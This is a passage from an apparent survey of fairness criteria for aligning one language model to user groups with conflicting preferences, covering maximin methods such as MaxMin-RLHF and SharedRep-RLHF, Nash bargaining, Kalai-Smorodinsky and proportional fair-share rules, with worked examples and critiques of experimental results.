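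One such reason is that a person behind the veil gambles with only their own prospects, whereas when the developer chooses p = 1, A always wins and B always loses. The members of B never had the even chance that made the gamble attractive. Harsanyi would say that imagining equal chances is just a way of giving everyone's interests equal weight. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, concludes that the two men were expressing different moral ideals rather than disagreeing about decision theory. On this reading, Rawls's version of the veil expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality between persons, while Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal concern for total benefit. This seems right, so no calculation behind the veil will settle which criterion a developer should use, although experiments have tested what people choose there.

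Rawls replied to the medical example that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and was never meant for a doctor choosing between patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". He pointed out that the same choice arises when a country divides medical resources among hundreds of thousands of patients, and asked at what number of people moral principles are supposed to change. His objection is good if "macro" only means large, but weaker if Rawls meant that maximin governs the basic institutions and that other principles apply to decisions made within them. On that interpretation, though, maximin wouldn't govern most choices about an AI model either, even one with a billion users, so a developer who wants to use it would need a separate argument for it.

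Harsanyi conceded that maximin is a useful approximation to average utility in fields such as taxation, partly because it requires less detailed comparison between people. He thought the two would recommend similar policies in most situations. The approximation is poor in the running example, where maximin lowers the average from 4.5 to 0.9.

### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was the first prominent attempt to train a language model on the maximin criterion. It is now the usual starting point for work on fairness between groups with different preferences. The method learns a reward model for each group, then trains one language model for everyone.

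The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model for each. The method then alternates between two steps, a procedure called expectation-maximisation:

- For each annotator, it calculates the probability that each reward model gives to all of that annotator's choices, and assigns the annotator to the model with the highest probability.
- It retrains each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it.

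Unlike the soft clustering of Chidambaram and colleagues, this counts all of an annotator's choices towards a single model.

The second stage maximises the lowest group reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model:

(lowest average reward of any group) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In each round, the algorithm scores the language model's responses with every group's reward model, finds the group with the lowest average reward, and updates the language model to raise that group's reward. It then checks again, since a different group may now be lowest.

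In the running example, training from an even mixture would begin with levels of 4.5 for A and 0.5 for B. B is lower, so the updates would favour b until p fell to about 0.1. Below that point A would be lower, and the updates would push p back up. The penalty can stop p before it falls to 0.1. With β = 0.1 the best policy is still p = 0.1, but with β = 1 it is about p = 0.27, which gives A 2.4 and B 0.73.

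Finding the lowest group also requires the reward models to share a zero point, which preference data alone don't supply.

### A diagnosis in regret and a remedy in levels

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their method with what they call an impossibility result about standard RLHF. It concerns the "alignment gap", which they define for each group as

(score of the best policy for that group) − (score of the RLHF policy)

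Both scores use the group's own reward function and include the KL penalty, so the gap between them is a regret. The paper shows that when a developer trains a single reward model on everyone's choices, the gap for a sufficiently distinctive group can't be zero. The lower bound on the gap grows as the group's preferences become more unusual and as its share of the data falls. The last step of the proof squares only part of an expression, so it supports a weaker bound than the one stated, though still above zero.

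The proposed method maximises the lowest level rather than minimising this gap. In the running example, this makes the largest gap much worse. Without a penalty, the largest regret is 1 under the policy with the highest average and 8.1 under the maximin policy. A developer worried about alignment gaps should choose minimax regret instead.

Having several reward models doesn't remove the impossibility either, because when groups want incompatible things, every shared policy leaves at least one of them with some regret. Separate reward models are still valuable because they let the developer see the conflict and choose how to resolve it.

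### What the experiments found

A small experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews for two simulated groups. The majority, 80%, preferred positive reviews, and the other 20% preferred short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an improvement, but the groups' wants were compatible, since the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment.

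The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with opposed wants. In one pair, one group wanted answers that a primary school pupil could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. GPT-4 simulated the annotators.

For this pair, Chakraborty and colleagues measured how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices. With equal numbers of annotators, it was right 66.8% of the time for the first group and 70.4% for the second. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority. With separate reward models and equal groups, the clustering placed every user in the correct group after four rounds.

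They then trained language models and asked GPT-4 how often each group would prefer the trained models' answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table shows these win rates as percentages.

| Group wants | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple answers (majority) | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Expert answers | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Concise answers (majority) | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
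| Detailed answers | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Friendly answers (majority) | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Unfriendly answers | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the middle column is the fair comparison. Against that column, the gains for minorities range from about 1 to 8 percentage points. They look larger against the last column, but that comparison is misleading. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The results favor MaxMin-RLHF, but most of the differences could be chance.

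A single model beat the original for both groups in every pair, which is also surprising because the groups wanted opposite things. Some of the improvement probably came from qualities both groups valued, such as clearer or more accurate answers.

### Training on the group with the largest loss

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) also focuses on the worst-off group, but defines it by training loss. Like the work of Chidambaram and colleagues, it builds on DPO. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice, so a probability of 0.8 gives a loss of about 0.22 and 0.5 gives about 0.69.

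The method minimises the largest average loss of any group. During training, it keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.5, one update with a step size of 1 changes the weights to about 60% and 40%. The next changes to the model favour the first group. The method also corrects for group size, so that a group isn't at a disadvantage merely because it has few comparisons.

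A high loss shows that the model predicts a group's choices badly, which may only be because those choices are noisy. It does not show that the group gets bad responses. Another difference from maximin is that the prompt includes a group label, so the model can learn to give A response a and B response b, which would leave neither with any regret. The method helps a model learn every group's preferences about equally well, without requiring the groups to share an answer.

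In simulations with two groups, the method had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary training. It also did better than giving more weight to smaller groups, especially when one group's preferences were harder to learn. The main test with real opinions used a 2-billion-parameter model and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with the same training without group weights, the method reduced the largest group loss and raised the lowest accuracy. The two groups that gained the most weight were those whose answers the model had predicted worst before preference training. These were Egypt and Japan, if the groups are numbered in the order the countries are listed. Japan had the most data of the five, with 712 questions, so a large group can also be hard to serve.

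Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method helps little when groups are equally large and equally easy to learn, and that it may lower average performance. They suggest a version with an adjustable balance between the worst group's performance and the average.

### When the worst-off group has little data

MaxMin-RLHF needs a good reward model for every group, which is hard to train if a group is small. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the MaxMin-RLHF film review experiment with different group sizes. They found that the minority had to make up about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

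The bound on the error in a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. With 10,000 comparisons and a 1% minority, the minority's model is trained on only 100, and its error bound is about ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000. A bad reward model can also cause the algorithm to misidentify the worst-off group and train for the wrong one.

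Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy, published at the AI conference AAAI in March 2026, is to have every group's reward model score responses on the same K traits, which the method learns from everyone's choices. Each group has its own weights for those traits. If the traits were brevity and positivity, one group might weight them 100% and 0%, and another 30% and 70%. The method therefore only has to learn a few weights from the minority's data, instead of a whole reward model. The second stage is still maximin training, with an added penalty for policies whose rewards are uncertain.

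The paper states an error bound for every group that shrinks with the size of the whole dataset. That seems too strong, because a group's weights still have to come from its own choices, and a group with no data could have any weights. The basic idea is sound, though, provided the groups do share traits.

The tests used simulated groups. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, and the minority wanted mostly positivity but also some brevity. For school mathematics problems, both groups gave correct answers a 20% weight, but the majority otherwise wanted short solutions and the minority wanted long, step-by-step ones. The table gives average scores; higher is better.

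| Task and minority share | Minority: MaxMin | Minority: SharedRep | Majority: MaxMin | Majority: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| Reviews, 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 |
| Reviews, 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics, 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.405 | 0.598 |
| Mathematics, 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.574 | 0.587 |
| Mathematics, 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.538 | 0.530 |
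| Mathematics, 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.522 | 0.599 |

On reviews, SharedRep-RLHF was better for both groups at every share in the table. The researchers emphasise the minority's scores, but under MaxMin-RLHF the majority had the lower score of the two groups. The maximin criterion uses the lower score, so the improvement with a 1% minority is from 0.445 to 0.687, which is larger than the one they highlight.

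In the mathematics results, SharedRep-RLHF did much better for small minorities, with the largest difference at a 5% share, where the minority's score rose from 0.137 to 0.288. But at 15% and 20%, MaxMin-RLHF gave the minority the higher score. The researchers write that this came at the majority's expense, but at 15% the majority also scored slightly higher under MaxMin-RLHF. Once a group has enough data, a separate reward model may describe it better than a combination of shared traits.

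A third test, on general dialogue, shows why the smallest group should not be assumed to be the worst off. The majority wanted mainly harmless responses, and the minority cared only about helpfulness. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The researchers present this as an improvement for the minority. If the two groups' scores are comparable, as maximin requires, the majority was already the worse-off group, and the method lowered its score further.

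## Nash bargaining: maximising the product of gains

Under Nash bargaining, the developer chooses the policy with the largest product of the groups' gains over their fallbacks:

maximise, over π in Π, (u₁(π) − d₁) × … × (uₙ(π) − dₙ)

A policy is eligible only if it leaves every group at or above its fallback. In the running example both fallbacks are 0, so the product of gains is 9p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. A gets 4.5 and B gets 0.5, each half of its maximum. The factor of 9 scales every policy's product equally, so the answer would still be p = 0.5 if response a were worth 2 or 900 to A.

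Maximising the product also gives a sensible answer in the earlier case of two users and three responses, where user 1 was nearly indifferent and user 2 cared a lot. With response 1 as the fallback, the best policy gives response 2 about 94% of the time and response 3 otherwise. It favours response 2 because that response gives user 1 half of their largest possible gain, while response 3 gives user 2 only a tenth of theirs. Minimax regret led to nearly the same policy, but only if the two users' numbers were on one scale, which maximising the product doesn't require.

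### Nash's axioms

The mathematician John Nash wanted to know what two people should expect from a chance to cooperate, such as a trade or a wage negotiation. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed that both are rational and equally good at bargaining, that they know each other's tastes, and that they can agree on a lottery as well as on a definite outcome. He used von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and set the value of no agreement to zero for each person. His solution follows from four conditions:

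- **Efficiency:** no other available agreement is better for both people.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping the two people leaves the set of possible utilities unchanged, they get equal utilities. Nash described this as "equality of bargaining skill".
- **Scale independence:** multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number doesn't change the agreement. Nash treated this as part of what utility means and did not list it separately.
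- **Independence of unused options:** removing agreements that the two people would not have chosen anyway doesn't change their choice.

The proof starts with the agreement that has the largest product and rescales each person's utilities so that this agreement is worth 1 to both. No available agreement can now have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small probability and otherwise gave the original agreement would have a product above 1, the maximum. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetric set whose edge is the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. In that symmetric set, efficiency and symmetry leave only the point (1, 1). The feasible set also contains this point, so by independence it is the solution there too.

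Dividing group A's utilities by 4.5 and group B's by 0.5 turns the feasible line into one from (2, 0) to (0, 2). This line is symmetric, so p = 0.5 follows without the independence condition.

Independence is the easiest of the four conditions to doubt. Suppose a safety rule prevents the model from giving response a more than half the time. A's best possible level falls from 9 to 4.5, but the Nash solution is still p = 0.5. A now gets its best possible level, while B gets half of its own. Someone might reasonably think A should give up something too, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution drops the independence condition for this reason.

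Nash did not aim for equal gains. In one of his examples, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, but this doesn't mean that Bill did better, because the two utility scales can't be compared.

### From a bargain to a measure of welfare

Users of an assistant don't bargain with one another, so a developer needs a reason to maximise the product of gains that doesn't depend on bargaining. In 1979 the economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura gave one by treating the product as a social welfare function, a rule that ranks all the possible arrangements for a society. They measured each person's gain from an "origin", a state as bad for everyone as any we can imagine, rather than from the no-agreement point.

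On this reading, a planner compares proportional changes. Moving from p = 0.5 to p = 0.6 raises A's gain by 20% and lowers B's by 20%. This multiplies the product of gains by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the move is slightly worse by this measure.

The product belongs to a family of welfare measures called power means:

W(u) = ((u₁^α + … + uₙ^α) / n)^(1/α)

Here each u is a positive level, or a gain if the fallback isn't zero. Setting α = 1 gives the average. As α approaches 0, the formula approaches the nth root of the product, which ranks policies as the product does. As α falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest u matters.

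| α | Best p | Level of A | Level of B | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average welfare) | 1 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| 0 (Nash product) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Minus infinity (maximin) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The policy for α = 0.5 is also the minimax regret policy. This holds for any two groups that each value only their own response, but it can fail with three. Minimax regret isn't a member of the family.

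The economist Hervé Moulin derives the family of rules that includes the Nash product in *Cardinal Welfarism*. He starts from a ranking without sudden jumps and adds three conditions. First, groups that a choice doesn't affect have no influence on it. Second, multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number doesn't change the ranking. Third, moving utility from a better-off group to a worse-off one never makes things worse, provided the total stays the same and the groups don't swap positions. Only the product also gives the same ranking when each group's utilities are multiplied by a different number.

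One of Moulin's examples has five people sharing a radio with five stations. Two of them each like only one station, which nobody else likes. The other three each like two of the three remaining stations. Maximising the average means never playing the first two people's stations. Under maximin, everyone hears something they like 29% of the time. Maximising the product plays each station 20% of the time, so the two inflexible listeners hear something they like 20% of the time and the three flexible ones 40%. Moulin considers this a sensible compromise, because people who are easy to please should get some benefit from it.

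He would prefer maximin to the product if the stations carried news from the listeners' home towns, because he would then count utility as a need rather than a taste. For tastes, he sees a considerable advantage in scale independence, because it removes one reason to misreport. Under average welfare a group benefits from exaggerating how much it cares, and under maximin it benefits from understating this. Neither tactic affects the outcome under the product, but claiming a higher fallback does.

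### What counts as a fallback

Suppose a rival assistant would give B a level of 0.4, while A's fallback stays at 0. The product is now 9p(0.6 − p), which is largest at p = 0.3. B's level rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and A's falls from 4.5 to 2.7 because B has a better alternative, even though B's wants have not changed.

In this example, the product always selects the midpoint of the mixtures that both groups would accept. Sometimes no mixture is acceptable to both. If A's fallback were 4.5 and B's were 0.6, A would need p to be at least 0.5 and B would need it to be at most 0.4. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) requires the problem to have at least one feasible outcome that gives every party at least its fallback.

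For an assistant's users, the fallback might be a refusal. This treats groups alike in that none gets an answer, but it isn't equally bad for everyone. People who think a request is dangerous may prefer a refusal to either response.

The untuned model is another candidate for the fallback. If it already gives response a 80% of the time, the fallbacks are 7.2 for A and 0.2 for B. Any change would leave one group below its fallback, so the only permissible policy is p = 0.8, and the developer would have to keep whatever bias the model started with. Real tuning usually improves responses for most people, which leaves some gains to share, but the starting point would still affect how the groups share them.

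If each group's fallback is a rival product, the groups with the best alternatives get the most. English speakers have many assistants to choose from, while speakers of a small language may have only one that works. Speakers of the small language would get less because they depend more on the developer.

Machine learning researchers have mostly chosen fallbacks for convenience. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes a method for training one model on several tasks that treats each small update as a bargain between the tasks, with no update as the fallback. The method in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) first finds an equilibrium between several competing training objectives, then uses their losses at that point as the fallbacks.

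Bargaining over each update does not guarantee a good final result for every objective. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained language models to be accurate, concise and clear, using nine established methods, including the bargaining method Nash-MTL. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, Nash-MTL improved conciseness and clarity, but accuracy fell from its peak. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it improved all three.

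### Whether bargaining power is a fair basis

A good negotiating position isn't a moral claim, and parts of bargaining theory make this objection hard to avoid. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his account to situations involving threats. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes how patience becomes bargaining power when two people take turns making offers.

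The same work gives an example in which maximising the product leaves a cautious person with less. Two people divide a pie. One person's utility is their share x, and the other, who dislikes risk, has a utility of √(1 − x), the square root of the remaining share. The product x√(1 − x) is largest at x = 2/3, so the cautious person gets only a third of the pie. People with little money often have good reason to avoid risks, and it seems unfair to give them less for being cautious.

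The objection is strong when the fallbacks are threats or rival products. It is weaker against Kaneko and Nakamura's version, in which a planner measures everyone's gain from the same terrible state, so market position has no influence. A developer can adopt that version by choosing the fallbacks itself, but it then has to defend its choice.

A remaining problem is that the product of gains doesn't reflect how much each group has at stake. Suppose response a mentions the Pell Grant to students who need it, while response b only has a tone that other users prefer. If each group gains nothing from the other's response, the Nash solution is still an even mixture of the two. Scale independence is useful when nobody can compare two groups' tastes, but here the developer knows that the students have more at stake, and the solution doesn't use that information.

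### When a group must get nothing

If the developer has to give the same response every time, maximising the product doesn't settle the running example. Always giving a and always giving b each leave one group with no gain, so both products are 0. Similarly, if no allowed policy can help some third group, every policy has a product of 0, including those that would greatly benefit A and B. A reasonable remedy is to first help as many groups as possible, then maximise the product of those groups' gains.

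Some researchers see it as an advantage that the product is zero whenever one party's score is zero. *GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant on the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's, so that high welfare for one can't make up for zero welfare for the other. The two parties are the user and the model, not groups of users, and the model's "welfare" is a score for answer quality, length and reasoning.

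Programs usually maximise the sum of the logarithms of the gains, which is equivalent to maximising the product but fails when a gain is zero. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) therefore requires every payoff to be slightly above zero. Another fix is to add a small constant to each gain, but this brings back the problem of comparing scales. With 0.1 added, always giving response a yields a product of 9.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 and always giving response b yields 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11, so a wins only because A's numbers are larger.

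### Learning several parties' preferences

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, were among the first to work out how a developer could learn several parties' preferences from comparisons and combine them in one policy. Their method assumes that the developer knows which party made each comparison. In their example of why this matters, three responses are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to half the population and 0, 0.5 and 1 to the other half. If the comparisons are pooled, the three responses look equally good. If the developer instead learns a separate reward function for each half and must pick one response, maximising the product of the two halves' gains selects the middle one.

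Like SharedRep-RLHF, the method first learns all the parties' reward functions together from a small number of shared traits. For each policy, it then calculates the lowest Nash product that is plausible given the limited data, and picks the policy with the highest such value. This guards against choosing a policy that looks good only because there is little data on it.

Zhong and colleagues prove that the policy's likely shortfall from the best policy shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons per party. The same bound holds if the developer maximises average welfare or the lowest level instead of the product. Under their assumptions, the amount of data needed gives little reason to prefer one of these criteria to another.

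In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, three prompts and nine possible responses, the method came closer to the best possible Nash product than separate reward models did, at every sample size. Pooling everyone's comparisons left a large gap that more data did not close. The new policy also did better than the pooled one on average welfare and on the lowest level. These results support keeping the parties' data separate, but they don't show that the product is a better goal than average welfare or maximin, because none of the rival methods optimised either of those with separate rewards.

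Comparisons don't supply a zero point, so Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to every party's scores to make them all positive. They acknowledge that different constants can lead to different policies. The constant works like a fallback below zero. In the running example, adding 1 to both groups' levels moves the best mixture from p = 0.5 to about 0.94. If each group's scores are centred on zero, the constant must exceed 4.5 to make all of A's scores positive, and the best policy is then p = 1, which is also the best policy under average welfare.

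### Retraining on data chosen by mixed tastes

A process that nobody designed as a bargain can also produce a Nash solution. Developers increasingly train models on the outputs of earlier models, keeping only the outputs that people like. If the selection always follows one taste, the model eventually produces little that doesn't suit that taste.

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, ICML 2026) studies a model repeatedly retrained on its own outputs, selected according to two tastes. In each round, the model produces several candidates. Taste 1 guides the selection with probability q, and taste 2 otherwise. The selection follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the selected outputs become the next round's training data. If the tastes are far enough apart, and each has little preference among outputs within the same favoured region, the model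 approaches a stable mixture that satisfies taste 1 a fraction q of the time.

This mixture maximises a weighted Nash product:

(gain of taste 1)^q × (gain of taste 2)^(1 − q)

The fallback for people with each taste is what they would get from a model that served only the other taste. If a fraction s of the outputs suit taste 1, the gains are proportional to s and 1 − s. Their weighted product is proportional to s^q × (1 − s)^(1 − q), which is largest at s = q.

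The calculation is correct, but it doesn't show that the outcome is fair. Whoever sets q determines the outcome, and a process in which the majority's taste guides 95% of selections also leads to a weighted Nash solution.

The result also holds only when both tastes are strong. In the running example, with q = 0.5 and many candidates per round, the process would settle at about p = 0.79 instead of 0.5. B's preference for b is mild, so a selection guided by B's taste still fairly often picks a, whereas one guided by A's taste almost never picks b. Unlike the Nash product, the process is sensitive to how much each group cares.

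An experiment with an image generator is more worrying for minorities, because a taste that guided 30% of the selections had almost no effect on the final model. Falahati and colleagues rewarded images that a classifier assigned to particular classes, such as aeroplanes, and measured the entropy of the results, which is higher when the images are spread more evenly over the classes. The entropy was 1.10 when two tastes had equal influence, but only 0.04 when q = 0.3. A 30–70 split between two classes would have an entropy of 0.61. If just two classes remained, the less favoured one made up under 1% of the images.

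### Deciding whose preferences to collect

A developer can apply the same family of welfare measures earlier, when deciding whose judgements to collect. Human judgements are expensive, so developers often use an AI model to predict most of them, and the predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to spend a limited budget for human judgements.

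They define a person's utility as the accuracy of the labels that represent them, so their method concerns fairness in the training data, not directly in the responses people get. The method repeatedly buys the label expected to raise total welfare the most. A parameter ρ serves the same purpose as α, with ρ = 0 giving the Nash product, and the developer can also give a chosen group extra weight. The main experiments use ρ = 1, which is average welfare, and ρ = −5, which is closer to maximin.

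The tests used simulated people from several regions. On the African dataset, with human labels for 20% of comparisons and ρ = 1, accuracy for the worst-represented tenth rose from 77.1% to 87.5%. Choosing the comparisons at random raised it to 81.8%. The welfare criterion made little difference. With no group given extra weight, changing ρ from 1 to −5 raised accuracy for the worst-represented tenth by at most 0.29 percentage points.

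One reason is that Ding and colleagues add 0.5 to every utility before applying the welfare formula. On the African dataset, the average utility before any human labels was about 0.82, and the average for the worst tenth was 0.77. With 0.5 added to both, a small improvement for someone in the worst tenth would raise the Nash product only about 4% more than the same improvement for an average person. Most of the benefit came from finding the comparisons the AI model was likely to get wrong.

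### Nash equilibrium is a different idea

Nash learning from human feedback uses Nash equilibrium, not the Nash product. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The players here are two policies that compete to give the response people prefer. No other policy beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) applies the idea without further training. The method samples several responses to a prompt, estimates how often people would prefer each one to each of the others, and calculates the equilibrium mixture. It uses no fallbacks and doesn't measure any group's gain. With the earlier 60–40 split in favour of B, the equilibrium policy gives b every time, whereas Nash bargaining between the two groups gives each response half the time.

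## Proportional criteria: equal shares of possible gain, or influence by group size

A "proportional" fairness criterion can require that every group get the same fraction of what it could have gained, whatever its size, or that each group's influence on the model match its share of the users. If one user in ten belongs to B, the first criterion gives p = 0.5 in the running example, and the second gives p = 0.9.

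### Equal fractions of the possible gain

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient policy that gives every group the same fraction of its largest possible gain:

(u₁(π) − d₁) / (M₁ − d₁) = … = (uₙ(π) − dₙ) / (Mₙ − dₙ)

In the running example, A's fraction is 9p/9 = p and B's is 1 − p, so the two are equal when p = 0.5. A then gets 4.5 and B gets 0.5, as under Nash bargaining.

A group's relative regret is one minus this fraction, so minimising the largest relative regret means maximising the smallest fraction. *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills* (2025) calls this the relative maximin rule. According to the paper, the rule selects the same outcomes as Kalai–Smorodinsky in convex problems, which include those where a developer can mix responses freely. With three or more groups, this equivalence needs a qualification, given below.

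The rule is both regret-based and level-based. If each group's scale runs from 0 at its fallback to 1 at its optimum, its regret is one minus its level, so minimax regret and maximin select the same policy. They differed in the running example, where minimax regret selected p = 0.9 and maximin selected p = 0.1, only because a is worth nine times as much to A as b is to B.

The philosopher David Gauthier arrived at relative regret while trying to explain why rational people would accept moral constraints. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), each party first claims the most it could get and then makes a concession. Its relative concession is the amount it gives up divided by the distance between its claim and its fallback. Gauthier argued for the agreement that minimizes the largest relative concession. The economist Yves Sprumont later gave axioms for a similar ranking, relative egalitarianism.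 It applies leximin to utilities scaled from 0 for each person's worst option to 1 for their best, so it needs no separate fallback.

### Monotonicity in place of independence

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that for two parties, A and B, only their solution satisfies four axioms. Three of these, efficiency, symmetry and scale independence, are also Nash's axioms. The fourth, monotonicity, replaces Nash's independence of unused options. It requires that B doesn't end up worse off after a change that leaves A's optimum where it was and doesn't lower B's highest possible level for any level A might get.

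Nash bargaining can violate this. Suppose the model can also give a compromise response worth 6.3 to A and 0.7 to B, which is 70% of each group's optimum. Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky both select it every time. The developer then revises the compromise so that it is worth 9 to A and 0.6 to B. For any given level for A, B can now do at least as well as before, because the developer can mix the revised compromise with b. But Nash bargaining selects the revised compromise every time, because that gives the largest Nash product, and B falls from 0.7 to 0.6. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the model gives the revised compromise about 71% of the time and b otherwise, and B rises to 0.714. Developers often revise their models, so it is useful to have a rule under which a group doesn't lose when its possibilities improve.

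The drawback of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is that options nobody would have used can change the outcome. The earlier safety rule that keeps p at or below 0.5 didn't affect the Nash solution, but it lowers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to p = 1/3, where each group gets two thirds of what is now its optimum. A drops from 4.5 to 3, although the rule would have allowed it to keep 4.5. This is reasonable if A never had a legitimate claim to more of response a. If the developer adopted the limit for its own convenience, A is worse off because of a restriction that didn't need to affect it.

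A problem that the philosopher Richard Braithwaite posed in 1955 shows how far apart the two solutions can be. Luke and Matthew want the same limited resource. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* gives these utilities:

| | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke gets his way | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew gets his way | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither gives way | 0 | 1/9 |

Under the Nash solution, Luke gets his way only 1/14 of the time. He ends up with 54% of his largest possible gain and Matthew with 94%. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, Luke gets his way 4/11 of the time and both end up with 68%. (The encyclopedia's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* print the second pair of shares as 4/14 and 7/14, which don't add up to one. The utilities above lead to 4/11 and 7/11.)

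Giving each party an equal fraction of its possible gain looks less attractive when one party hardly cares. In the earlier case of two users and three responses, user 1 was nearly indifferent and user 2 strongly preferred response 2. With response 1 as the fallback, the Kalai–Smorodinsky policy gives response 2 about 64% of the time and response 3 otherwise. Compared with always giving response 2, user 2 loses 3.2 units and user 1 gains less than 0.004. Nash bargaining gave response 2 about 94% of the time, and minimax regret gave it almost always. *Fair Utilitarianism* remarks that economists have criticised scales from 0 to 1 almost as often as they have used them, and cases like this are a good reason for that criticism.

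As with Nash bargaining, the result depends on the fallbacks. The rival assistant that raised B's fallback to 0.4 would lower p to 0.375, compared with 0.3 under Nash bargaining. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (Binois, Habbal and Picheny, 2021) uses the solution to balance competing design goals in engineering. It describes a standard default that doesn't depend on rivals, in which each goal's fallback is the worst result it gets under any efficient option. With two groups of users, each group's fallback is what it gets when the other has its way, which is 0 for both A and B.

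### Three or more groups

With more than two groups, exactly equal fractions may be wasteful. Suppose we add a group C that is equally happy with a and b, so its fraction is always 1. If A and B get equal fractions, each gets at most a half, so making all three fractions equal would mean making the model worse for C without benefiting A or B. *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games* proves that with more than two parties, the equal-fractions solution isn't always efficient, and no efficient solution keeps all the other properties that characterise it for two.

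The usual remedy is to give up exact equality and maximise the smallest fraction, which gives p = 0.5 and leaves C alone. Gauthier's rule does the same, which is why the *Notes* distinguish it from Kalai–Smorodinsky for three or more parties. Ties remain possible. If the developer could choose between two wordings that differ only in their effect on C, the smallest fraction would be 0.5 either way. Imai's *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (1983) resolves such ties by applying leximin to the fractions, and shows that this is the only solution satisfying a modified set of axioms. These axioms again include independence, but only for cases where the parties' optima stay the same.

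None of these versions accounts for group size. *The Asymmetric Leximin Solution* (Driesen, 2012) adds a weight for each party, and a developer could use group sizes as the weights. With weights of 9 and 1, the running example would give p = 0.9. But the axioms don't explain why size should matter, and starting from individual users helps to explain it.

### A shared model as a public good

Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, study how a group should share a public good, which all its members must consume together. One example is a public television station dividing its airtime between languages. Each person likes or dislikes each option, and their utility is the share of time given to options they like. A single model policy is also a public good, since every user faces the same mixture of responses.

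Their starting point is that each of n people owns 1/n of the decision. From this they derive several guarantees:

- **Individual fair share:** everyone gets an option they like at least 1/n of the time.
- **Unanimous fair share:** if a fraction s of the people have identical preferences, they get an option they like at least a fraction s of the time.
- **Average fair share:** if a fraction s of the people all like some option, their average utility is at least s, even if they disagree about other options.
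- **Core fair share:** no coalition could do better by taking its share of the decision and using it separately.

The last condition defines the core. A coalition S, with |S| of the n people, can object to policy π if there is another mixture π′ for which

(|S| / n) · uᵢ(π′) ≥ uᵢ(π) for everyone in S

and the inequality is strict for at least one of them. The left side is what a member would get if the coalition's mixture applied for its share of the time and the member got nothing for the rest. A policy is in the core if no coalition can object.

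Suppose nine users want a, one wants b, and each gets 1 from their preferred response and 0 from the other.

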